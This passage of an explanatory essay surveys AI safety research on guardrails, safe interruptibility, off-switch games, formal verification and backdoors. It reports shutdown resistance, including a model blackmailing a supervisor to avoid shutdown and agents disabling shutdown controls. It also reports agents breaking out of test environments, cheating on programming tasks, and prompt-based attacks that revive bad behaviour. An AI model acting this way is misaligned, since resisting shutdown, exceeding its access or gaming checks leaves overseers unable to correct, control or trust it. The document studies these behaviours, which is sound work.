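The guardrail requires every hypothesis to assign a probability to harm, so someone must define harm. Bengio and colleagues propose defining it in ordinary language and treating different readings of the definition as different hypotheses. A guardrail that considers all plausible readings therefore applies the strictest one. This is safer than picking one reading in advance, but it may lead to many refusals when people disagree about what a phrase means, as with "severe misinformation". Cohen and Hutter's agent needs no definition of harm, but it needs a mentor who avoids the harm.

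As long as the records are correct, the data cannot distinguish harm from *recorded* harm. One hypothesis may be that harm occurs when children fall ill, and another that it occurs when the platform's database lists them as ill. An agent could avoid harm under the second hypothesis by altering the database. Bengio and colleagues point out that a sufficiently cautious guardrail keeps both hypotheses until the records are first wrong. The guardrail can therefore refuse the first attempt to tamper with the database if tampering counts as harm under the first hypothesis.

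If an attempt succeeds, the false records become evidence against the true hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis gives a false record a probability of one in a million, while a rival gives it one in two. One such record makes the true hypothesis 500,000 times less probable relative to the rival, which may be enough to drop it from the list. The theorem does not cover this case, because its proof assumes that the data come from the true hypothesis. A troll farm could weaken the guardrail without changing its code, by posting false reports that the platform accepts as observations.

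## Stopping a learning system without teaching it to resist

A guardrail can let a harmful action through, so people also need a way to stop a system while it is running. A switch is easy to install, but a system that keeps learning also learns from being stopped, and may learn to avoid the switch.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, somebody shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. A trip outside therefore gives an average reward of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside. A recommender could learn something worse in the same way. If moderators halt it whenever an anti-vaccine video spreads during office hours,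 it may learn to promote the video at night.

### Forced actions and learned values

Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a change in the robot's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each situation. When somebody presses the button, the robot switches with probability θ_t to another policy, such as "go back inside", and otherwise continues with π.

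The way people stop the robot changes what it records. If a person grabs it while it is fetching a box, it records that fetching a box earned 0, and its estimate of the value of fetching falls from 1 to 0.5. If a button makes the robot turn back, it records that turning back earned 0, and its estimate for fetching stays at 1.

The learning algorithm must also keep the two apart. *Q-learning* maintains a table of values Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. When an action earns r and leads to situation s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards

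r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′ and γ discounts later rewards. Ignoring the discount, going outside is worth 1, because the best thing to do there is to fetch a box. *Sarsa*, another standard algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the robot actually took next. If half of those actions are forced returns, going outside is worth 0.5 and the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa gains the property if its update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy in place of the forced one.

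A robot is *safely interruptible* if, for any rule for pressing the button and any forced behaviour, there is a sequence θ_t tending to 1, where θ_t is the probability that the button works at step t, for which the robot's own policy eventually does as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions. The button has to fail sometimes, or the robot might never discover what its other actions lead to. The proof allows, for example, θ_t = 1 − c/ln t, with c at most 1. With c = 1, the button still fails about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration.

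The proof assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. This excludes irreversible harm, a main reason to want a stop button. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result that allows permanent mistakes, but it applies to an idealised agent that no computer can run. They assume throughout that the reward is correct. If it is wrong, the robot will keep repeating whatever made people press the button, because it learns nothing from the interruptions.

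### Two cars on a narrow road

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017), from the EPFL group, extends the idea to several agents that learn at once. Its example is two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in front and Bob behind. The cars earn reward for speed and lose some for following too closely. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, but never when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision.

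Suppose Bob's car earns 10 a minute at full speed and 4 when Adam brakes, and tailgating costs it 1. If Adam brakes half the time when he has room, the averages are:

| Bob's car | Adam never brakes | Adam brakes when he has room |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance | 10 | 7 |
| Tailgates | 9 | 9 |

Bob's car learns to tailgate, so Adam can't brake safely when it snows and he needs to. Nobody interrupted Bob's car, so using a safely interruptible algorithm in each car separately would not help. A malicious Adam could also brake on purpose to teach Bob's car dangerous habits, which would make him a Byzantine operator.

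The earlier definition relies on an optimal policy, but the best policy for one car depends on what the other learns, and agents that learn together may never settle on an optimum. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore defined *dynamic safe interruptibility* by how the agents learn. It has two conditions:

- *Exploration survives.* For some sequence θ_t tending to 1, the agents still try every action in every situation infinitely often.
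- *Updates do not depend on interruptions.* Given the agents' current tables Q_t, the situation s and the action a, the probability of each possible new table is the same for every θ:

P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s, a, θ) = P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s, a)

Q-learning meets both conditions if every agent sees what the others do. Bob's car then has separate entries for keeping its distance, worth 10 when Adam drives on and 4 when Adam brakes. If Adam brakes more often, the car updates the second entry more often, but neither value changes.

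Agents that see only their own actions fail the second condition. Bob's car then stores a single value for keeping its distance, and that value depends on how often Adam brakes. The proof uses a simpler game, in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 but picks at random 20% of the time. When the first agent plays 0, their choices match 10% of the time without interruptions, but only 1% of the time if interruptions take effect 90% of the time.

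The fix is to tell all agents whenever someone interrupts one of them, and to have them discard that step. Bob's car then ignores the minutes in which Adam braked, and the value of keeping its distance returns to 10. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting such records can bias learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that it does not if the interruption depends only on the current situation and not on what happens next. If the car deleted steps because they ended in a skid, it would learn that skids never happen. Deletion also wastes data. If people interrupt each car independently in 10% of steps, 35% of the steps remain with ten cars, but only about 0.003% remain with a hundred.

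The theorem protects the tables, but not necessarily the choices based on them. Bob's car may still tailgate if it predicts from experience that Adam will brake whenever he has room. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest extending the second condition to everything that affects the choice. They left neural networks, which replace the table in most modern systems, to future work.

### When being stopped is evidence

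Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, calls the problem part of *corrigibility*, the broader aim of building agents that let people correct them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts the original 2015 definition, which requires an agent to tolerate or assist correction, not to deceive or manipulate its programmers, to tend to repair broken safety measures, and to preserve people's control as it changes. Safe interruptibility covers much less. A robot that learns as if nobody will press the button again has no reason to guard against the button, but it also has no reason to repair it if it breaks. Hoang's programmed corrigibility, which he made Bob's task, requires more, because Alice would gain by improving the system that judges it.

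Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a reason why an agent would keep its switch working. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U and the robot does not. The robot can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the human decide. A rational human permits the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth

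E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of the better option, acting or switching off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 80% and −20 with probability 20%. Acting is then worth 4 on average, and waiting is worth 8. Here, unlike in safe interruptibility, the robot learns something about the action from the human's decision.

The argument requires a robot that aims at the human's benefit, is unsure what that is, and can consult a competent human without penalty. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, and bypassing the human is better once e exceeds a third. A robot that is 98% sure the action is good bypasses anyone who errs more than about 4% of the time, and a robot that is certain defers only to a human who never errs. Bypassing the human is sometimes right, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler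 to preschool, but a robot can also be certain and wrong. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, likewise found that when the human is fallible, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's wishes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real systems usually treat their goals as settled, which would remove their incentive to defer.

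Even a perfectly rational human may not be enough to ensure that an assistant lets itself be switched off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for.

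| | Code for old system | Code for new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should permit the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, the average payoff is 1.75. So even an assistant that shares the human's goals does best to act without asking her sometimes, and she may be unable to tell this from disloyalty. Giving her more information can make the assistant defer to her less.

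### Designing agents that accept shutdown

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proved that no single reward can secure corrigibility in every environment where an agent can switch itself off, tamper with its reward, or reach catastrophic outcomes that are rewarded. He proposed five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. In a one-round game, an agent with these objectives always waits for approval. If the agent has to learn the objectives, the probability of a violation stays small as long as the learned version is accurate for every possible course of events, which testing cannot confirm. Nayebi also proved that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good.

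Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, instead train agents to be neutral about when they are shut down. Their agents collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delays shutdown. The reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the ideal agent presses the button half the time and collects as much as it can either way. A language model trained on text versions of the task scored 0.96 out of 1 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness. In a later version of the paper, models could pay to influence when they were shut down. Training reduced the average probability of paying from 62% to 30% for a Qwen model and from 42% to 23% for a Llama model.

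Thorstad objects that this neutrality makes the agent pick the short run half the time, however much more it could achieve in the long one. He also doubts the theorems that predict resistance. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) proves one of them for a trained agent in a new situation. The theorem treats all reward functions that fit the training situations as equally likely, and most of these favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that real models carry over what they learned from similar situations. That is a good reason to doubt the theorem's probabilities, but it doesn't establish what models will do.

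### Whether language models stop when asked

Developers usually train a language model and then deploy it with fixed parameters, so stopping it in use does not change what it has learned. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) makes the same distinction between training, when it matters how interventions are treated, and the study of a finished policy, when it does not.

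The interruptibility theorems become relevant again if the developer trains the next model on records of use. Counting interrupted runs as failures could reward behaviour that avoids interruption. Leaving them out risks biasing learning, because people often stop an agent for what it has just done, so which records are deleted depends on the outcome. Developers also commonly use policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of learning a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether these methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

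A model may also resist shutdown without having learned from an interruption, because it can read that a shutdown is coming before its task is finished. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested more ordinary situations. They replayed recorded work sessions up to a random point, inserted one of six requests to stop, and recorded the agent's response. The agent could first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. In 63,000 tests of seven models, agents failed to comply 0.8% of the time on software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on those from Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in sessions with real developers.

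The researchers also ran tests without the signature check. In separate tests, they hid 32 false requests per model in files and query results, and the correct response was to keep working. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped by false requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
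| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, a model that obeys its operator may also obey a stranger. But doubt about the sender does not explain all non-compliance. In the developers' sessions, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed the signature. Some agents put the task first or wanted to finish work that was nearly done. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was almost used up, it wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the two sets of software tasks, most non-compliant agents kept issuing commands without refusing or asking for a delay.

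These tests begin when the request arrives, so an agent that prevented people from sending one would count as fully compliant. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents a chance to interfere earlier. In two of its seven office-style tasks, the agent could take a shortcut by disabling or altering the controls that would shut down a training run or a virtual machine. The other shortcuts included taking another team's budget and overriding maintenance controls. Ten models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases. That figure covers all seven tasks, so it is not a rate of resistance to shutdown. Blocking the permitted way of completing the task raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing that the task was critical had no comparable effect.

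## Proving that a whole system is safe

In the shutdown tests, the agents were already at work when the request to stop arrived. If a system can do irreversible harm within seconds, people need to know beforehand that it is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a general way to prove this. Their design has three parts:

- a world model of the system's surroundings,
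- a *specification*, which states formally which outcomes are acceptable, and
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

In the general form "if φ, then ψ", φ is the world model and ψ is the specification. If the verifier succeeds, the guarantee holds however developers built the AI system, even if it is a neural network that nobody understands.

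### Two aircraft, 25 seconds apart

Suppose a neural network advises a pilot to climb, descend or carry on. Another aircraft is approaching at the same altitude, and the two will pass in 25 seconds. The specification requires them to be at least 100 feet apart vertically when they pass.

In the world model, the pilot responds within 5 seconds, the aircraft then climbs at 25 feet per second, and the other aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 10 feet per second. The model only limits the other aircraft's vertical speed and doesn't predict what its pilot will do, so the proof has to cover everything the pilot could do within that limit.

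The verifier must show that the network advises a climb for every combination of sensor readings this situation can produce, and that it continues to advise it until the aircraft have passed. It must also show that climbing is enough. The aircraft gains 25 × 20 = 500 feet, and the other gains at most 25 × 10 = 250 feet, so they pass at least 250 feet apart.

If the pilot takes 12 seconds to respond, the worst case is only 75 feet. If the other aircraft carries the same network and its pilot reacts equally fast, both climb 500 feet and may collide. The proof is still correct, because the world model excluded both cases. Real collision-avoidance systems coordinate their advice by radio to deal with the second case.

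### How strong each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No measured guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against human ones | Ordinary language that an AI interprets | Standard tests |
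| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
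| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | As 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | As 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier is at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because people need to understand only the program that checks the proof, which can be a few hundred lines long. The aircraft example has a level 3 specification, a level 9 verifier and a world model that is level 3 if aviation experts have audited it. A video platform that wants to rule out "severe misinformation" would probably have to describe it to a language model in plain English, which is a level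 2 specification.

An imperfect world model also weakens a guarantee over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A power-grid controller that acts once a second takes a million steps in under 12 days. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound has dropped to 37% by then.

### Bounding a neural network's outputs

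To verify a neural network, a program has to bound its output over a whole set of inputs, including those nobody has tried. A typical *neuron* computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs 0 if the sum is negative. Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose a controller orders a correction of size y, and the specification is y ≤ 1.5. The quickest method bounds each neuron separately. Neither of the two neurons can exceed 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because it allows for both neurons reaching 1 at once, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

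Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y = −x. Otherwise h₂ is 0 and y = x. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the specification. But n neurons can create up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

Tighter bounds make most of the splitting unnecessary. Over this range, h₁ never exceeds the line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ never exceeds (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels, which gives y ≤ 1. Leading tools compute such lines layer by layer and split only where the resulting bound is still too loose.

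In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, took five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scored five possible pieces of advice. One property the researchers checked was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone. They proved this for all 42 networks the property covered. Another property was false, and their program found a situation in which a network violated it. They also proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long on the hardest cases.

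Verifiers now handle much larger networks. By 2022 the annual competition for such tools included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But for image classifiers, verifiers usually check only that the answer stays the same when a given image changes very slightly. Allowing larger changes leaves more neurons undecided and makes the proof much harder. A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16, and there is no formula to verify for most of what people want from it.

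### Certificates for a whole sequence of decisions

A *certificate* covers a whole sequence of outputs. A bound on one output doesn't show that a power grid will stay stable, because each correction changes the situation for the next one. Suppose a number V, computed from the state of the grid, is never negative, starts at 1, and is at least a million in any state where the grid has collapsed. If a verifier proves that V never rises on average from one step to the next, the chance that the grid ever collapses is at most one in a million. The proof behind Bengio and colleagues' guardrail uses the same inequality.

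Unlike the engineer's tests, the certificate needs no clean trials, but the bound holds only in the world model.

Certificates suit AI because good ones are hard to find but much easier to check. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the current plan of a British research programme, Nora Ammann proposes that AI search for certificates and a small trusted program check them.

### What AI theorem provers change

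For a long time, proofs about software took too much work for most uses. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) needed about 200,000 lines of proof for the 8,700 lines of code at the core of an operating system. Ammann notes that in a later US military project, verified components such as seL4 held up under sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

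AI has made long machine-checked proofs routine. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which settled a question about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

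Somebody still has to check that the theorem is the right one to prove. This is easy for VP ≠ VNP, because the statement is short and experts agree on what it means, but harder for a firewall. Suppose an operator asks an AI for a firewall and a proof that no unauthorised message gets through. A firewall that blocks everything meets this specification, so the operator also has to specify that authorised messages get through, how quickly, and under what load. A capable optimiser may exploit any omission, as Russell and colleagues' vacuum cleaner did.

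Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions. Her programme therefore also funds tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and assumptions they had not noticed.

### When the test network was online

An assumption can be false for a reason as ordinary as a configuration error. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, mentions agents that broke out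 of test environments and accessed government systems among the incidents that have damaged public trust in AI.

If the testers had first proved that no outside system could be harmed, using a world model in which the test network was isolated, Lean would have accepted the proof, but the break-ins would still have happened.

A separate program could have tested the assumption, for instance by trying to reach an outside address every minute and halting the test if it succeeded. Dalrymple and colleagues include such monitors in their design for a self-driving car. When road conditions no longer match the world model, a backup system with a smaller specification and weaker assumptions takes over. Monitors can check only assumptions that have been written down, so writing them down is useful even without a proof.

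### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple started the programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

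In late 2025 the programme dropped a plan to spend £18 million on a team that would train specialised AI for the work, and moved the money to software tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before and wants to make society more resilient instead.

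The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that some of the theoretical projects have closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's on learning theory, while others continue, such as an Oxford project on certifying AI agents. The main open call offers £20 million for three to six teams, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each, according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*. The teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that an outside partner will attack each verified system. Such attacks can expose false assumptions that the proof itself cannot.

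Starting with software is a retreat from the original aim of requiring a proof of safety before powerful AI can act on the physical world. But it is sensible, because software has clearer specifications than a power grid and needs a much smaller world model.

### Programs that no verifier can judge

Some critics think that proofs of AI safety are impossible in principle. They usually cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program always behaves safely. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with an adversary. Given a verifier that classified every AI system correctly, the adversary could write a system that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict.

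This rules out a verifier that works on every system. Developers can still build systems that a particular verifier can prove safe, and deploy only those. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops, so in principle a program could check every input. For a collision-avoidance network with five 32-bit inputs, that means about 10⁴⁸ cases, which is why practical verifiers compute bounds instead.

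Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that checks each output and replaces unacceptable ones with a harmless default. The result always meets the filter's standard, whatever the network does, just as the short program that deletes video H works with any recommender. An agent that runs in a loop may never produce a final output to check, so they suggest limiting the number of steps.

### Hidden behaviour and rare behaviour

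Cryptography limits what testing can reveal about even a small network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that trains a model for a customer. The company can add a hidden check for a digital signature. Anyone with the secret key can then alter an input slightly so that it carries a valid signature, and the model gives whatever answer they want. Finding such an input without the key is as hard as forging the signature, so no feasible amount of testing will reveal the backdoor.

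Someone who reads the code might see the hidden check. But the researchers proved that, for certain simple networks and under cryptographic assumptions, even a customer with all the parameters and training data can't efficiently tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

Verifying those finished networks doesn't help. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored model as clean, so if it could quickly certify the clean ones, anyone could use its verdicts to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. But the backdoor in these networks is in the random numbers used for training, so a customer can keep it out by supplying those numbers and checking the training. A filter on the outputs also works whether or not the model has a backdoor.

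Language models can misbehave without anyone having planted a backdoor, because training may make a behaviour rare without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two authors. The badly behaved one has weight α and the well-behaved one has weight 1 − α. Alignment training reduces α, but a prompt in the bad author's style raises it again. If each sentence of the prompt favours the bad author by a factor of about e^β, then after n sentences

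odds of the bad author ≈ α/(1 − α) · e^(βn)

With β = 1 and α at one in a million, the bad author is about as likely as not after 14 sentences and 99% likely after 19. If training makes the behaviour another thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only seven more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues also proved that neither protective instructions at the start of a conversation nor choosing the best of several answers guarantees safety. They used the method to make Llama models misbehave. The theorem assumes that the two authors remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets. It doesn't apply if α is zero or if the operator keeps prompts shorter than the attack requires, and it doesn't cover a separate filter on the answers. But a low rate of bad behaviour in tests is poor protection against people who write their own prompts.

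### Is safe learning impossible?

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the much stronger claim that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction. Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task. Yao argues that to teach a rule safely, they would need examples from every context, and that producing those examples would require the list they don't have.

People can often state and check an important property of a system without being able to write all its rules. For instance, the collision-avoidance networks learned from a large table of examples, but the rule about an intruder straight ahead takes one sentence to state, and a program proved that the rule holds for every input it covers.

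Yao also offers five mathematical arguments, but none of them establishes the general claim.

| Yao's argument | Objection |
|---|---|
| Safe systems make up a zero share of all possible systems, so training can't find them. | If a filter can check the property, the filtered system is safe for any parameters. |
| Verifying safety is coNP-complete. | This concerns the hardest cases. Katz and colleagues faced a similar obstacle and still verified real networks. |
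| A system can learn to avoid rare disasters only from many examples of them. | Cohen and Hutter's idealised agent avoids disasters that have never happened, with a mentor's help. |
| The rules of safety contain too much information for any feasible network. | A rule that is stricter than necessary can be very short. |
| Training for capability works against safety. | Whether it does depends on the training, so experiments have to settle it. |

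The fourth argument also conflicts with the paper's own description of safety as "a highly compressible concept". Yao reports that a Lean version of the main theorems is in progress. Lean could confirm that the theorems follow from the assumptions, but the assumptions are the weak point.

Examples alone can't provide a worst-case guarantee for a property that nobody can state or check. One option Yao recommends is to limit systems to what people can verify, which is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

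### Whether anyone can model the world

A better objection is that the physical and social world is too complicated to model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can measure the world precisely enough for strong proofs to apply to it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this. Whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, depends on facts about human cells, not just on physics. People are even harder to model, because a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a general AI, and probably one that nobody could interpret.

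Their answer is to allow for uncertainty, for instance by setting limits in the model on what people might do instead of predicting it. This works for the other pilot, since the proof holds as long as the other aircraft climbs at no more than 16 feet per second, the rate at which the worst case is exactly 100 feet. The same approach fails for a video platform. If the world model lets viewers react in any way, it includes reactions in which vaccination collapses whatever the platform recommends, so no recommender can be proved safe. To narrow the model, somebody would have to know the limits of how millions of people influence one another.

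Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can carry out a dangerous plan only if it can predict the world well, so accurate enough models must be possible. I don't find this reassuring about a recommender, which can do harm by accident without predicting anything about vaccination.

A malicious system also needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to check every plan the system might choose.

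Their last and more convincing reply is that every safety method rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that other people can criticise them. The approach also has uses that need hardly any model of society. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

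### Training for good behaviour without proof

When nobody can write a specification, developers train models to behave well and measure the results. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested how far such training carries over to new situations. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They then compared this model with one given the same amount of training on ordinary data alone.

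The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. In another run, the added conversations were all about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1, so it still cheated often.

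No theorem predicts this transfer, which extends to situations nobody specified. But the scores are averages over test questions, and Wolf and colleagues calculate that an attacker may need only a few more sentences to overcome even a very large drop in bad behaviour. The trained model did resist harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning better than the comparison model, though the researchers have not yet isolated the reasons.

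Developers can combine training with proof. A power company could let a trained model propose settings for the grid and apply only those that pass a verified check. The proof would cover the settings, but the company would still depend on training for everything else the model does, including its advice to the engineers who write the next specification.
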